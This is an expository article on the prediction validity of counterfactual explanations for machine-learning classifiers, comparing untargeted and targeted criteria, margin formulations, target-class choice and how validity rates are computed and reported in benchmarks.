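# Prediction Validity of Counterfactual Explanations: Untargeted, Targeted and Graded Measures

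## Counterfactual explanations and what counts as a model's prediction

A counterfactual explanation shows how the input to a machine-learning model would have had to differ for the model to predict something else. In the usual example, an automated system refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 a year, and the applicant learns that an income of £45,000 would have secured it. The example comes from *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), a law-journal article that brought the idea into machine learning. Three years later, *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* (Verma, Dickerson and Hines, 2020) already reviewed 39 papers proposing algorithms that find such changes to the input.

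Researchers call the changed input a counterfactual for short. The explained model is the model whose prediction the counterfactual is meant to explain. The original class is the class this model predicts for the unchanged input, which is refusal in the example.

Wachter and colleagues give counterfactual explanations a fixed form. Each lists the actual values of some variables, gives alternative values for them, and states the different score the model would have returned with everything else held constant. Ideally, the alternative values are as close as possible to the actual ones. Wachter and colleagues draw here on David Lewis and other philosophers, who analysed "if it had been otherwise" statements by way of the closest possible world in which the "if" holds. One refusal usually has several counterfactuals. Verma and colleagues give the example of Alice, who is refused a mortgage by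 a bank whose model uses her income, credit score, education and age. She might succeed with $10,000 more income, a new master's degree, or some combination of the two.

A counterfactual explanation can be found by running the model on a changed input and reading its output, without understanding the model's internals. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades. Even that network had 941 weights, far too many interacting parts to describe usefully to a student, whereas a counterfactual for one student fits in a sentence. Wachter and colleagues hope that such sentences will help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time.

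A counterfactual explanation describes the model, and the model may be wrong about the world. For example, if someone trusts a person for being a Capricorn, a good counterfactual explanation is that they would not trust that person had he been born under another sign. Wachter and colleagues generated counterfactuals for a network that predicts law students' grades. They asked what would bring a student's predicted grade to the average, and allowed the race variable only the two values it has in the data. The counterfactuals for black students changed their race to white. This shows that the network's output depends on race, but not what makes a good law student.

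European law has since given counterfactual explanations some practical weight. In 2017 Wachter and colleagues argued that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation contained no binding right to an explanation, but in February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, found that it does. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), merely handing over an algorithm does not explain such a decision, but it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result. In the judgment itself, the court left the Austrian court free to find such an answer sufficient.

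### From scores to a predicted class

A counterfactual explanation depends on the model's prediction changing, so the definition of "prediction" matters. A classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes, produces more than one output that could be called its prediction.

First come the raw scores, one per class, which the field calls logits. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total:

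p_j = exp(o_j) / Σ_k exp(o_k)

where o_j is the logit of class j and p_j its probability. The online textbook chapter *Softmax Regression*, from Dive into Deep Learning, works through a picture with logits of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog. The exponentials are 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35. Dividing by their sum of about 13.1 gives probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10.

The highest-score rule then picks the class with the largest number, here chicken. Because the exponential function always rises, the class with the largest logit also has the largest probability, so the rule gives the same result on either list. In formulas the rule is written "arg max". *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (2026) checks validity this way, by taking the arg max over the counterfactual's class probabilities and testing whether it is the desired class.

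A model's probabilities can change while its predicted class stays the same. Softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, and each gap equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. Adding 5 to all three logits above therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged. Dividing them by 4 (a "temperature" of 4) shrinks the gaps and brings the probabilities to roughly 0.31, 0.42 and 0.26, but the ranking is the same and the predicted class is still chicken. Two models can therefore agree on the class of every input and disagree on nearly every probability.

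With two classes, either probability determines the other, so only one is needed. Many systems use a threshold rule, which assigns the favourable class when the score or probability is at least a chosen cut-off t. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule in its loan example. The applicant is 32, earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in the bank, and their score is below t. The counterfactual raises the bank balance to $14,000, which brings the score to t or above.

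Someone chooses the threshold t after the model has produced its scores. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, from the manual for the widely used software library scikit-learn, distinguishes the statistical problem of estimating the chance of rain from the decision whether to take an umbrella. The library's default threshold is a probability of 0.5 or a raw decision score of 0, and scikit-learn's *Post-hoc tuning the cut-off point of decision function* warns that this may not be the best choice for the task.

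The threshold rule and the highest-score rule agree at a threshold of 0.5, ties aside, but can disagree at any other threshold. Suppose a lender requires a 0.8 probability of repayment. An applicant whose probability rises from 0.40 to 0.60 is now predicted to repay under the highest-score rule but still gets no loan. In terms of logits, the lender requires the repayment class to lead by at least log(0.8/0.2), about 1.39, while the highest-score rule requires only a positive lead. The same changed input is a successful counterfactual under one rule and a failure under the other, so a claim that the prediction changed is incomplete unless it specifies the rule.

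Some work treats a model's prediction as a number rather than a class. *counterfactuals* (2023) documents an R package that does this. For classifiers, the number is usually the score or probability of one class of interest. In this package, a counterfactual succeeds when the number is in a desired set of values. The definition also covers models that predict quantities, such as the law-school grades.

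A classifier's decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted class switches, and finding a counterfactual means crossing it. In softmax regression, the simplest model of the kind described above, each logit is a weighted sum of the input's features plus a constant. The boundaries are therefore flat, forming straight lines if there are two features and planes if there are three. The model predicts each class in the region where that class has the highest logit. With two classes and a cut-off of 0.5, the boundary lies where both probabilities equal one half, and raising the cut-off moves it further into the favourable side. With three classes, a region can border both of the others, so leaving it may lead to either class.

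Neural networks with hidden layers can have curved boundaries, and other models can have more irregular ones. Günther and colleagues show the boundary of a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. In their example, a person who follows the counterfactual's advice and then goes further in the same direction ends up back on the wrong side. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (2026) notes that inputs near a boundary need only a small movement to change class, but that the nearest crossing may lead to a region where the data contain few examples of the new class.

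### Why validity comes first

A counterfactual is valid if the explained model's prediction changes as required, either to any other class or to one chosen in advance. People also want counterfactuals to be close, sparse and plausible, among other things. Closeness, also called proximity or similarity, means a small distance from the original input, because it is more useful for Alice to hear that $10,000 more would be enough than that $50,000 more would. Sparsity means changing few features, on the grounds that people find shorter explanations easier to understand. Plausibility means that the counterfactual should resemble real data. The first counterfactuals for the law-school network were implausible because they gave students a race of 0.3 or −1.0, when that variable can only be 0 or 1.

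Early work on counterfactual explanations concentrated on validity and closeness, and other demands came later, according to *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 14 methods on 18 datasets. The list of demands has kept growing, and *Counterfactual explanations and how to find them* (Guidotti, 2022) lists eight properties.

Unlike the other metrics, validity is part of the definition of a counterfactual. Guidotti defines a counterfactual as an input that differs minimally from the original but receives a different decision, and a counterfactual explainer as a function that returns valid counterfactuals, or an empty set when it finds none. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) sorts the metrics from 362 publications on evaluating explanations into 41 groups. Its companion website, run by the German research centre DFKI, also bases validity on the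 definition of a counterfactual, which must result in a different prediction.

A more practical reason is that, without a validity requirement, the best possible counterfactual would be the original application, unchanged. It has zero distance from the original, alters no features, and is plausible because it describes a real applicant. The other qualities are therefore informative only among inputs that change the prediction. Guidotti's definition of sparsity reflects this by comparing a counterfactual with other valid ones.

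The demands also conflict with each other. An input close to the original tends to get a similar prediction, as *counterfactuals* points out, and that may be far from the desired one. The search procedure of Wachter and colleagues therefore penalises both distance from the desired output and distance from the original input. A method that gives closeness too much weight will return small, realistic changes, some of which still leave the applicant refused.

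### A loan model with three classes

Two-class examples hide many of the differences between measures of validity, because leaving one class means entering the other. Most researchers test on two-class problems. Of the 13 classification datasets in the benchmark by Furman and colleagues, ten have two classes, and for the other three the evaluation covers only a selected pair of classes. The differences are easier to see in a loan model with a third outcome.

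A hypothetical lender uses a model that sorts applications into Refuse, Review and Approve, where Review sends the file to a loan officer. The lender applies the highest-score rule. For one application, the model returns probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, so the original class is Refuse. Logits of 1.79, 1.10 and 0 would produce these probabilities, as would any three logits with the same differences between them. The applicant wants Approve.

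A search now produces four candidates, each a changed version of the application, and the lender runs them through the same model. The table doesn't list which features each candidate changes, because validity depends only on the model's output.

| Input | Refuse | Review | Approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original application | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Candidate A | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Candidate B | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
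| Candidate C | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.46 |
| Candidate D | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.93 |

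## Changing the prediction to any other class or to a chosen class

Under the highest-score rule, the model predicts Review for candidate A in the loan table (0.42 against 0.38) and Approve for B and D, while C stays in Refuse (0.52 against 0.46). Candidate A is no longer refused, but the applicant wanted an approval and would get a loan officer's review instead. The two criteria that researchers use for validity give different results for A.

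Write f(x) for the class that the explained model predicts for an input x, and x′ for the counterfactual. Untargeted validity requires

f(x′) ≠ f(x)

so any class other than the original one will do. Targeted validity needs a target class t, which someone picks in advance and which differs from the original class. It requires

f(x′) = t

Dembinsky and colleagues use the name "prediction validity" for both formulas. They add that a factual explanation must instead show an input that keeps the original predicted class.

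An untargeted counterfactual answers the question "Why Refuse?", for which any nearby application with another outcome will do, while a targeted one answers "Why Refuse and not Approve?", which requires an approved application. People who study explanation call the actual outcome the fact and the alternative the foil. *Alterfactual Explanations* (2022) describes counterfactual explanations as answers to "Why not ...?" questions and uses "target class" as another name for the foil's class. The foil of an untargeted counterfactual is any outcome except Refuse, and the search procedure determines which of these outcomes the applicant sees.

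| Candidate | Predicted class | Untargeted | Target: Approve | Target: Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Review | valid | invalid | valid |
| B | Approve | valid | valid | invalid |
| C | Refuse | invalid | invalid | invalid |
| D | Approve | valid | valid | invalid |

Three of the four candidates pass the untargeted test, two pass when the target is Approve, and one passes when the target is Review. With Approve as the target, C fails because its prediction stayed at Refuse, and A fails because its prediction moved to Review. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023), which uses the targeted criterion for images, notes that with more than two classes the classifier may assign a generated image to a class that is neither the original nor the target. A targeted failure alone therefore doesn't show whether the prediction changed.

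### How the two criteria relate

Every counterfactual that passes a targeted test also passes the untargeted one, because if f(x′) = t and t differs from f(x), then f(x′) differs from f(x). A counterfactual can pass the untargeted test but fail a targeted one, as A does when the target is Approve.

The argument holds only if the target differs from the original class, which is nearly always the case. *Counterfactual Explanations for Oblique Decision Trees* (Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada, 2021) mentions a variant in which the target equals the original class and the person wants to stay in it on better terms. For example, someone whose mortgage the bank has already approved might look for a lower initial payment that still gets approval. Such a result can pass its targeted test without any change of class, and most people would hesitate to call it a counterfactual.

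With two classes, the criteria are the same because the prediction can only change to one other class. *Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject* (2022) starts with a definition that includes a target prediction, then assumes a two-class problem and so drops the target from its notation.

With K classes there are K − 1 possible targets. The inputs that pass the untargeted test are exactly the inputs that pass one of the K − 1 targeted tests, pooled together. This gives a simple relation between the nearest counterfactuals. Let c be the original class and d(x, x′) the distance between the original input and the counterfactual. Then

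min over all x′ with f(x′) ≠ c of d(x, x′) = min over all t ≠ c of [ min over all x′ with f(x′) = t of d(x, x′) ]

The nearest untargeted counterfactual is either the nearest application with outcome Review or the nearest one with outcome Approve, whichever is closer. The nearest counterfactual for a chosen target is therefore never closer than the nearest untargeted one, and is usually further away.

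Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada use the same idea inside a single target class. They study decision trees, which send an input through a series of tests to a leaf, where each leaf carries a class and covers one region of the input space. Searching the whole space for the nearest input of a given class is awkward, because the tree's output jumps at the edges of the regions. Searching one region is easy. So they find the nearest point in each leaf of the target class and keep the best, which gives the exact answer. (They note that the search for adversarial examples, inputs altered to trick a model, is formally the same problem.)

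When each test concerns a single feature, every region is a box, and the nearest point in a box can be found one feature at a time. If the applicant's value for a feature lies within the box's range, it stays the same; otherwise, it moves to the nearest end of the range.

Suppose a second lender uses a tree of this kind with two features, income and debt. The tree classifies an applicant with an income of £30,000 and a debt of £8,000 as Refuse. To keep the sums simple, we treat a pound of income and a pound of debt as equally hard to change.

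| Leaf | Class | Nearest application in the leaf | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income at least £45,000 | Approve | Income £45,000, debt £8,000 | £15,000 |
| Income below £45,000, debt at most £2,000 | Approve | Income £30,000, debt £2,000 | £6,000 |
| Income from £35,000 to below £45,000, debt above £2,000 | Review | Income £35,000, debt £8,000 | £5,000 |
| Income below £35,000, debt above £2,000 | Refuse | The original application | £0 |

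The nearest counterfactual for Approve is to pay off £6,000 of debt, which leads to the nearer of the two Approve leaves. The nearest one for Review is to earn £5,000 more, so this is also the nearest untargeted counterfactual. An applicant who follows it makes a change £1,000 smaller than outright approval requires, but the application then goes to a loan officer for review.

When methods are compared, one that may stop at any new class has an easier task than one that must reach a given class, so its counterfactuals should look closer even if its search is no better. This ordering is guaranteed only for the true nearest points, because an approximate search can return an untargeted counterfactual that lies further away than a targeted one from a better search.

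The nearest counterfactual may also not be unique. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, follow the closest-possible-world tradition and collect every input outside class c that differs from the original input in the fewest features. Their example classifier has three on/off features and returns 1 when the third is on or when the first two are both on. The input has only the first feature on, so it gets 0. Turning on either the second or the third feature changes the class, so their explanation is "the second or the third".

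Their example has two classes, so changing the prediction to any other class is the same as changing it to the chosen class. With three classes, the two may differ. If the Review leaf in the second lender's tree began at £36,000, the applicant would have two equally near counterfactuals, one in Review and one in Approve, and the untargeted criterion would not favour the approval.

Ignatiev and colleagues also define a stronger kind of explanation, which fixes some features and guarantees that the class differs from c however the remaining features vary. The definition requires only that the class not be c, so in a three-class model the explanation can cover some inputs classified as Review and others classified as Approve. Their construction avoids this because it starts from one input that the model does not classify as c and fixes features that are sufficient for that input's class.

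### The criteria as class margins

Comparing class names gives a yes or a no, but many search methods need the same condition as an inequality between scores. They can use the class margin of a target t, which is the score of t minus the highest score among the other classes. The margin is positive exactly when the highest-score rule predicts t.

Němeček, Pevný and Mareček (2024), in *Generating Likely Counterfactuals Using Sum-Product Networks*, write out this inequality for both criteria, and believe nobody had formalised it in this way before. They use mixed-integer optimisation, in which a solver looks for the best solution that satisfies the constraints, and some of the unknowns can only be yes or no. Validity is one of the constraints, so any input the solver returns is valid. If it finds no input that meets them all, it returns nothing.

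Write o_k for the logit of class k at the counterfactual, and τ for a required lead, which is zero or more. For a chosen target t, the constraint is

o_t − o_k ≥ τ for every class k other than t

which means that the class margin of t is at least τ. For an untargeted counterfactual, Němeček and colleagues give every class k other than the original class c a switch g_k, which is 0 or 1:

if g_k = 1, then o_k − o_c ≥ τ
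if g_k = 0, then o_k − o_c ≤ τ
the sum of all g_k is at least 1

If a switch is on, its class must lead the original class by at least τ. The last line requires at least one switch to be on. With two classes, the network typically has one raw output whose sign decides the class, so the constraints reduce to a single condition. The output must be at least τ if it was negative for the original input, and at most −τ if it was positive.

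The margins for the loan table follow from its probabilities, as the logarithms of their ratios.

| Candidate | Largest lead over Refuse by another class | Class margin for Approve |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | −0.74 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| C | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| D | 3.15 | 3.15 |

With τ = 0, the verdicts are those already given. Němeček and colleagues suggest a larger τ for more certainty about the decision, which widens the difference between the criteria. At τ = 0.25, candidate B still passes the untargeted test, because Approve leads Refuse by 0.49, but it fails the targeted test, because Approve leads Review by only 0.19. The untargeted constraint compares each new class with the original class, not the new classes with each other. A larger τ therefore makes it more certain that the prediction is no longer Refuse, but not which class has replaced it. The scale of τ also depends on the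 model, since a temperature of 4 cuts every margin to a quarter.

The switches allow other criteria too. Němeček and colleagues mention requiring the original class to have the lowest score of all, which means that every switch must be on. In the loan table, this stricter-looking rule accepts Candidate B, since Refuse has 0.25 and both other classes have more. It rejects Candidate D, the most convincing approval in the table with 0.93 for Approve, because Refuse has 0.04 and Review has 0.03.

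### Targeted explanations in logic

Researchers who explain classifiers with formal logic make the same distinction, but they start from the feature values that the decision depends on and often don't consider distances. Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, work with necessary reasons. A necessary reason is a set of the input's feature values that can be altered to change the class, where altering only some of them would not be enough.

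Their main example is a college admissions classifier that rejects an applicant with an SAT score below 1450, a medium grade average, a failed essay and a failed interview. The failed interview alone is a necessary reason, since passing it changes the decision. The medium grade average and the failed essay together are another, but they must change in the right way. Raising the grades to high and passing the essay gets the applicant in, whereas lowering the grades and passing the essay does not. A necessary reason consists of only the features to change, while a counterfactual also includes their new values.

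For targets, Darwiche and Ji use a smaller classifier with two features, X and Y, each with two possible values, and three classes. The input has X = x₂ and Y = y₁, and its class is c₂. There are two necessary reasons for c₂:

- X = x₂. Changing X to x₁ moves the input to class c₁.
- Y = y₁. Changing Y to y₂ moves the input to class c₃.

Each of these changes is an untargeted counterfactual, and each alters one feature, so closeness doesn't distinguish them. If the person wants c₃, only one necessary reason remains, Y = y₁, and changing it guarantees c₃. Changing X is a good answer to "why c₂?" but doesn't help with "why not c₃?".

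Darwiche and Ji compute the targeted answer by changing only how they label the leaves of the tree. To explain why the input is in c₂, they mark the c₂ leaves true and all others false. To explain why it is not in c₃, they mark the c₃ leaves false and all others true.

Relabelling the classes turns either question into a two-class problem. For the loan applicant, the untargeted question becomes how to move from Refuse to "not Refuse", which combines Review and Approve. The targeted question becomes how to move to Approve from "not Approve", which combines Refuse and Review. If the model has only two classes, no merging is needed, and Darwiche and Ji note that targeted explanations then reduce to the basic kind. So a method that was built for two classes and needs only the predicted class can serve either criterion once the model's outputs are relabelled.

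### Choosing the target class

The targeted criterion does not specify how to choose the target class t. Researchers choose it in several ways, and the choice can change the measured results, as a later section discusses.

The person who receives the explanation often wants a particular class. *Evaluating Counterfactual Explanation Methods on Incomplete Inputs* (2026) assumes that the user specifies the desired class and requires only that the counterfactual be classified as that class. *CounterNet* (2021), which trains one network to produce both predictions and counterfactuals, likewise assumes a desired outcome for every input in its extension to several classes.

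When one class is clearly desirable, researchers can use it as the target for everyone. *GradCFA* (2026) does this on two medical datasets, targeting normal weight in obesity data and a normal fetus in fetal health data. The untargeted criterion would be a poor substitute here because a change from overweight to obese would satisfy it.

Sometimes no user has a preferred target class, because the counterfactuals are for the model's developers. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) uses counterfactuals while training a classifier. For each input it selects, it draws the target at random, with equal probability, from the classes that the model does not currently predict. For the loan application, the target would be Review or Approve, each half the time. Random targets seem sensible for training because they spread the counterfactuals over all the other classes, but they would be a strange choice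 when explaining a decision to an applicant.

The runner-up class is another possible default. It is the class with the second-highest score on the original input, which is Review in the loan example, at 0.30. It costs nothing to find, since the model has already produced the scores. People may expect the runner-up to be the closest class as well, but it need not be. In softmax regression, with its flat boundaries, the straight-line distance from the input to the boundary between its class c and another class k is

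(o_c − o_k) / ‖w_c − w_k‖

where w_c and w_k are the two classes' lists of weights and the double bars stand for the length of their difference. The runner-up has the smallest gap on top, but the bottom of the fraction matters too. For the loan application the gap is 0.69 for Review and 1.79 for Approve. Suppose the weights of Refuse and Review are similar, with a difference of length 0.2, while those of Refuse and Approve differ by 1.0. The distances are then about 3.5 to the Review boundary and 1.8 to the Approve boundary. The runner-up is Review, and the nearest other class is Approve.

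Another way to pick a plausible target is to use real examples. *CoLa-DCE* (2024), a method for explaining image classifiers, searches a reference dataset for the closest image that the classifier assigns to a different class, and takes that class as the target. It measures closeness between the classifier's internal representations of the images, such as the outputs of one layer. The image it finds stands in for the nearest untargeted counterfactual, so the method doesn't have to search the input space. The target depends on the reference data, and a class with no images there can never be chosen.

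Smyth and Keane (2021), in *A Few Good Counterfactuals*, also take the target from a real example, and they argue explicitly for the stricter test. Their method first collects pairs of real cases that have different classes but differ in only a few features, at most two in the main experiments. In lending, a pair might be a refused applicant and an approved one who differ only in income and savings. For a new refused applicant, the method finds a similar refused applicant from one of the pairs. It then builds candidates by changing only the features of the new application on which that pair differs, using values from the approved partner or from other approved cases.

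The method then has to check the candidate with the model. An earlier version by Keane and Smyth used a "class change" test, which checks untargeted validity. The 2021 version uses a "same class" test, which requires the candidate to get the class of the real case whose values it borrowed. If the model puts the borrowed-income application in Review, the application passes the class change test but fails the same class test.

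Smyth and Keane give two reasons for using the same class test. It is harder to pass, because it accepts only one class, while the class change test accepts any of n − 1 when there are n classes. It also keeps the candidate close to the real cases that inspired it, which should make the candidate more plausible. The plausibility argument is the better one, since difficulty alone doesn't make a test better. If the method copies an approved applicant's income and the result is not an approval, the approved applicant no longer explains much.

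But sharing a predicted class with a real case doesn't guarantee being near it, because a class's region can be large and include areas with no cases in the data. The experiments don't settle this either, because they use the same test throughout. They run on ten datasets and vary the number of borrowed pairs and the number of features that may differ.

The experiments do show that strictness need not leave many people without an explanation. A single pair often produced no acceptable counterfactual, but with enough pairs (up to 100), the method found at least one for more than 80% of the test cases on every dataset.

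The target can also be a set of acceptable classes. The targeted criterion is the special case where the set contains one class, and the untargeted criterion is the case where it contains every class except the original. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada allow such a set, or alternatively a separate cost for each class, so that a search can trade off a better outcome against a larger change. *counterfactuals* similarly allows a set of desired values for numerical predictions.

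Intermediate target sets are useful when some changes of class are undesirable. Suppose the lender adds a fourth outcome, Refer for suspected fraud. An applicant who would accept either Review or Approve can specify those two classes as the target set. The untargeted criterion would also count a fraud referral as a success.

### Why papers disagree about the definition

Papers often cite the same source for different definitions of validity. The clearest case is *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2020), the paper behind DiCE, a widely used tool that generates several varied counterfactuals at once. It defines validity as the fraction of returned examples that have "a different outcome than the original input", with duplicates counted once. This wording describes the untargeted criterion, but the formula next to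 it tests for one particular class, because it counts the examples with f(c) > 0.5, where f(c) is the model's output for the counterfactual c.

In that paper the wording and the formula match because Mothilal and colleagues assume that the model has two outcomes and that the original input received the unfavourable one. An output above 0.5 is then both different and desired. If the original input could have either outcome, an applicant who already scored 0.7 would satisfy the formula with no change of class. A single number also can't identify the class when the model has more than two outcomes.

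Mothilal and colleagues' paper is about two classes, so it can fairly be read as using either definition, and later papers read it differently. Mamun, Soumma and Ghasemzadeh (2026), in *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health*, credit it with the untargeted definition, the fraction of unique counterfactuals for which f(c) ≠ f(x), and credit Verma and colleagues' 2020 review with the targeted one. *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes*, also published in 2026, cites Mothilal and colleagues for the targeted definition.

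Some papers contain both definitions. *Generating Counterfactual Explanations Under Temporal Constraints* (2025) follows Guidotti in defining a counterfactual as a minimally different input with a different prediction, then follows Verma and colleagues in describing validity as changing the prediction to the desired class. Němeček and colleagues define validity in their main text as a prediction of a different class, and give the formulas for both criteria only in an appendix on models with more than two classes. Their experiments use two-class data.

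Few people noticed the difference between changing the prediction to any other class and changing it to a chosen class, because the two are equivalent when there are only two classes. *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations* (2023), a review, calls the two-class model the most classical case, and *CounterNet* reports that earlier papers, including the one by Mothilal and colleagues, mainly evaluated on two classes. *Evaluating Counterfactual Explanation Methods on Incomplete Inputs* assumes two classes and calls the extension to more of them "straightforward". That is true of either formula alone, but the formulas are no longer interchangeable when there are more than two classes.

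*Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* formally defines a counterfactual as an input whose predicted class differs from the original, but its validity score requires the desired class. These requirements are equivalent on four of its five datasets, which have only two classes. They can differ on the fifth, MNIST, which contains handwritten digits in ten classes. If the desired class is 3 and the method changes an 8 into an image that the model classifies as a 5, the result is a counterfactual by the paper's definition but fails by its validity score.

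## The validity rate: counting the counterfactuals that succeed

Either criterion gives a yes or a no for a single counterfactual. To judge a method that generates counterfactuals, researchers run it on many inputs and report the fraction of counterfactuals that pass, called the validity rate. Many papers call it the success rate, and papers on text classifiers often call it the label flip rate.

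Suppose a method explains N inputs and returns one counterfactual x′_i for each input x_i. The untargeted validity rate is

(1/N) Σ_i 1[f(x′_i) ≠ f(x_i)]

and the targeted validity rate, with a target t_i for each input, is

(1/N) Σ_i 1[f(x′_i) = t_i]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI* (2021) gives the untargeted formula and points out that it uses only the model's predictions, never the true label. Samoilescu, Van Looveren and Klaise (2021), in *Model-agnostic and Scalable Counterfactual Explanations via Reinforcement Learning*, use the targeted version. For the four candidates in the loan table, the untargeted rate is 75%, and the targeted rate is 50% for Approve and 25% for Review.

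DiCE returns several counterfactuals per input, so its validity rate for one input is the number of distinct valid ones divided by k, which in the experiments of Mothilal and colleagues is the number requested. They call this rate a fraction of the examples returned, which is accurate only if the method returns all k.

### Requested, returned and valid

Suppose a lender requests one counterfactual for each of 40 refused applicants. The method returns 20, and the model approves 18 of them. The validity rate is 90% if we divide by the number returned (18/20) and 45% if we divide by the number requested (18/40). The first rate estimates how likely a returned explanation is to work, and the second estimates how likely an applicant is to get a working explanation at all.

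Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, distinguish coverage, the fraction of requests for which a method returns a finite, changed candidate, from base validity, the fraction of returned candidates that the model puts in the target class. The lender's method has 50% coverage and 90% base validity, which multiply to give the 45%. Because coverage counts only changed candidates, a method can't raise it by returning the original application.

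Their benchmark contains an example of each kind of failure. ROAR-LIME searches for a counterfactual using a linear approximation of the model. It returned a candidate for every request on a wine-quality dataset, but only 72.8% of these were valid for the model itself. APΔS samples small changes to the model's parameters to check that a counterfactual survives them. Its base validity was 100% on every dataset, but on the breast-cancer data it returned nothing for 9.6% of requests. Both base validity and coverage are needed to reveal these failures.

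It isn't always obvious which denominator a paper uses. Samoilescu and colleagues define validity as the percentage of counterfactual instances that the model classifies as intended, which sounds like a fraction of those returned, but they almost certainly count empty outputs as failures. One method they test looks up the nearest training example that the model already assigns to the target class, so whatever it returns should be valid, yet its validity on the Adult census data is 91%. They explain that the method fails when no training example satisfies the constraints, which would account for the other 9%.

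### Time limits, duplicates and averages

When the exact solver that Němeček and colleagues use returns nothing, no input meets the constraints. If a search returns nothing because it ran out of time, a valid counterfactual may still exist.

All of APΔS's failures on the breast-cancer dataset were time-outs. Kostrzewa and Zięba gave the method 30 seconds per request on a laptop, and it reached that limit on 43 of its 3,093 requests across four datasets. Every other method averaged under two seconds. Samoilescu and colleagues allowed 10 seconds, and cut the population size of one rival's genetic search to a tenth to fit within that limit, which they say did not significantly affect its performance. A validity rate over requests therefore depends partly on the hardware and the time limit. Setting a limit is reasonable, since applicants won't wait indefinitely, but the rate is hard to interpret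 without knowing what the limit was.

Duplicates matter when a method returns several counterfactuals per input. If an applicant requests five and receives five valid ones, three of them identical, the plain rate is 100%. DiCE's formula counts only the three distinct counterfactuals and gives 60%. This is a sensible rule for a tool meant to return varied counterfactuals. When Mothilal and colleagues requested ten counterfactuals per input on COMPAS, a reoffending dataset with only one continuous feature, most of the next best method's output was duplicate or invalid. The rule is easy to satisfy with continuous features, however, because two incomes that differ by a penny count as distinct.

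The last choice is how to average. Suppose one applicant gets ten counterfactuals, all valid, and another gets two, of which one is valid.

| Way of averaging | Calculation | Validity rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pool all counterfactuals | 11 of 12 | 92% |
| Average within each applicant, then across applicants | (100% + 50%) / 2 | 75% |
| Count applicants with at least one valid counterfactual | 2 of 2 | 100% |

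Pooling gives more weight to applicants for whom the method finds many counterfactuals, who are probably the easy cases. *Performance Evaluation*, a manual page for the Julia package CounterfactualExplanations, describes a default that averages within each input and an option to return the separate zeros and ones. Smyth and Keane counted the test cases with at least one acceptable counterfactual.

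### What published comparisons found

In an early large comparison, Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues (2021) used their software library, *CARLA*, to run 11 methods under common conditions. They trained a small neural network and a logistic regression on each of three datasets: Adult, Give Me Some Credit (which concerns financial distress) and COMPAS. They then generated counterfactuals for the people with an unfavourable prediction. Their "success" column gives the fraction of counterfactuals that changed the prediction as intended.

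| Method | Adult, network | Adult, logistic | Credit, network | Credit, logistic | COMPAS, network | COMPAS, logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR-LIME (network) or AR (logistic) | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| Wachter's method | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| CLUE | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| FACE, distance version | 0.99 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
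| Six others, including DiCE | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

AR solves an optimisation problem over the coefficients of a linear model to find the change that minimises a cost function. A neural network has no such coefficients, so AR-LIME first fits a linear approximation around the input. Pawelczyk and colleagues found that the resulting change often failed to flip the prediction, so they had AR produce 150 candidate changes per person and searched among those. The numbers in the first row are low even with this wider search.

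These results are five years old and describe particular implementations, but they still show how much the validity rate depends on the model. On Adult, Wachter's method succeeded for everyone with the logistic regression and for half with the network.

Samoilescu and colleagues published their comparison in the same year. They trained a generator by reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever the model assigned its output to the target class. They tested on up to 1,000 inputs per dataset with randomly drawn target classes. The table gives targeted validity in per cent, averaged over five classifiers and three random seeds.

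| Method | Adult | Breast cancer | Covertype | Portuguese bank | Spambase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LORE | 18.1 | 26.0 | 15.2 | 19.1 | 9.5 |
| Nearest training example | 91.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| DiCE, random search | 99.9 | 100.0 | 92.7 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| DiCE, genetic search | 33.9 | 60.9 | 72.1 | 91.0 | 40.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 98.6 | 99.2 | 86.8 | 98.3 | 99.2 |

LORE trains a small rule-based model to imitate the explained model near the input and derives its counterfactuals from the rules. Samoilescu and colleagues attribute LORE's low validity to poor imitation, since a counterfactual that crosses the rule-based model's decision boundary may not cross the explained model's. ROAR-LIME's failures on the wine data probably have a similar cause.

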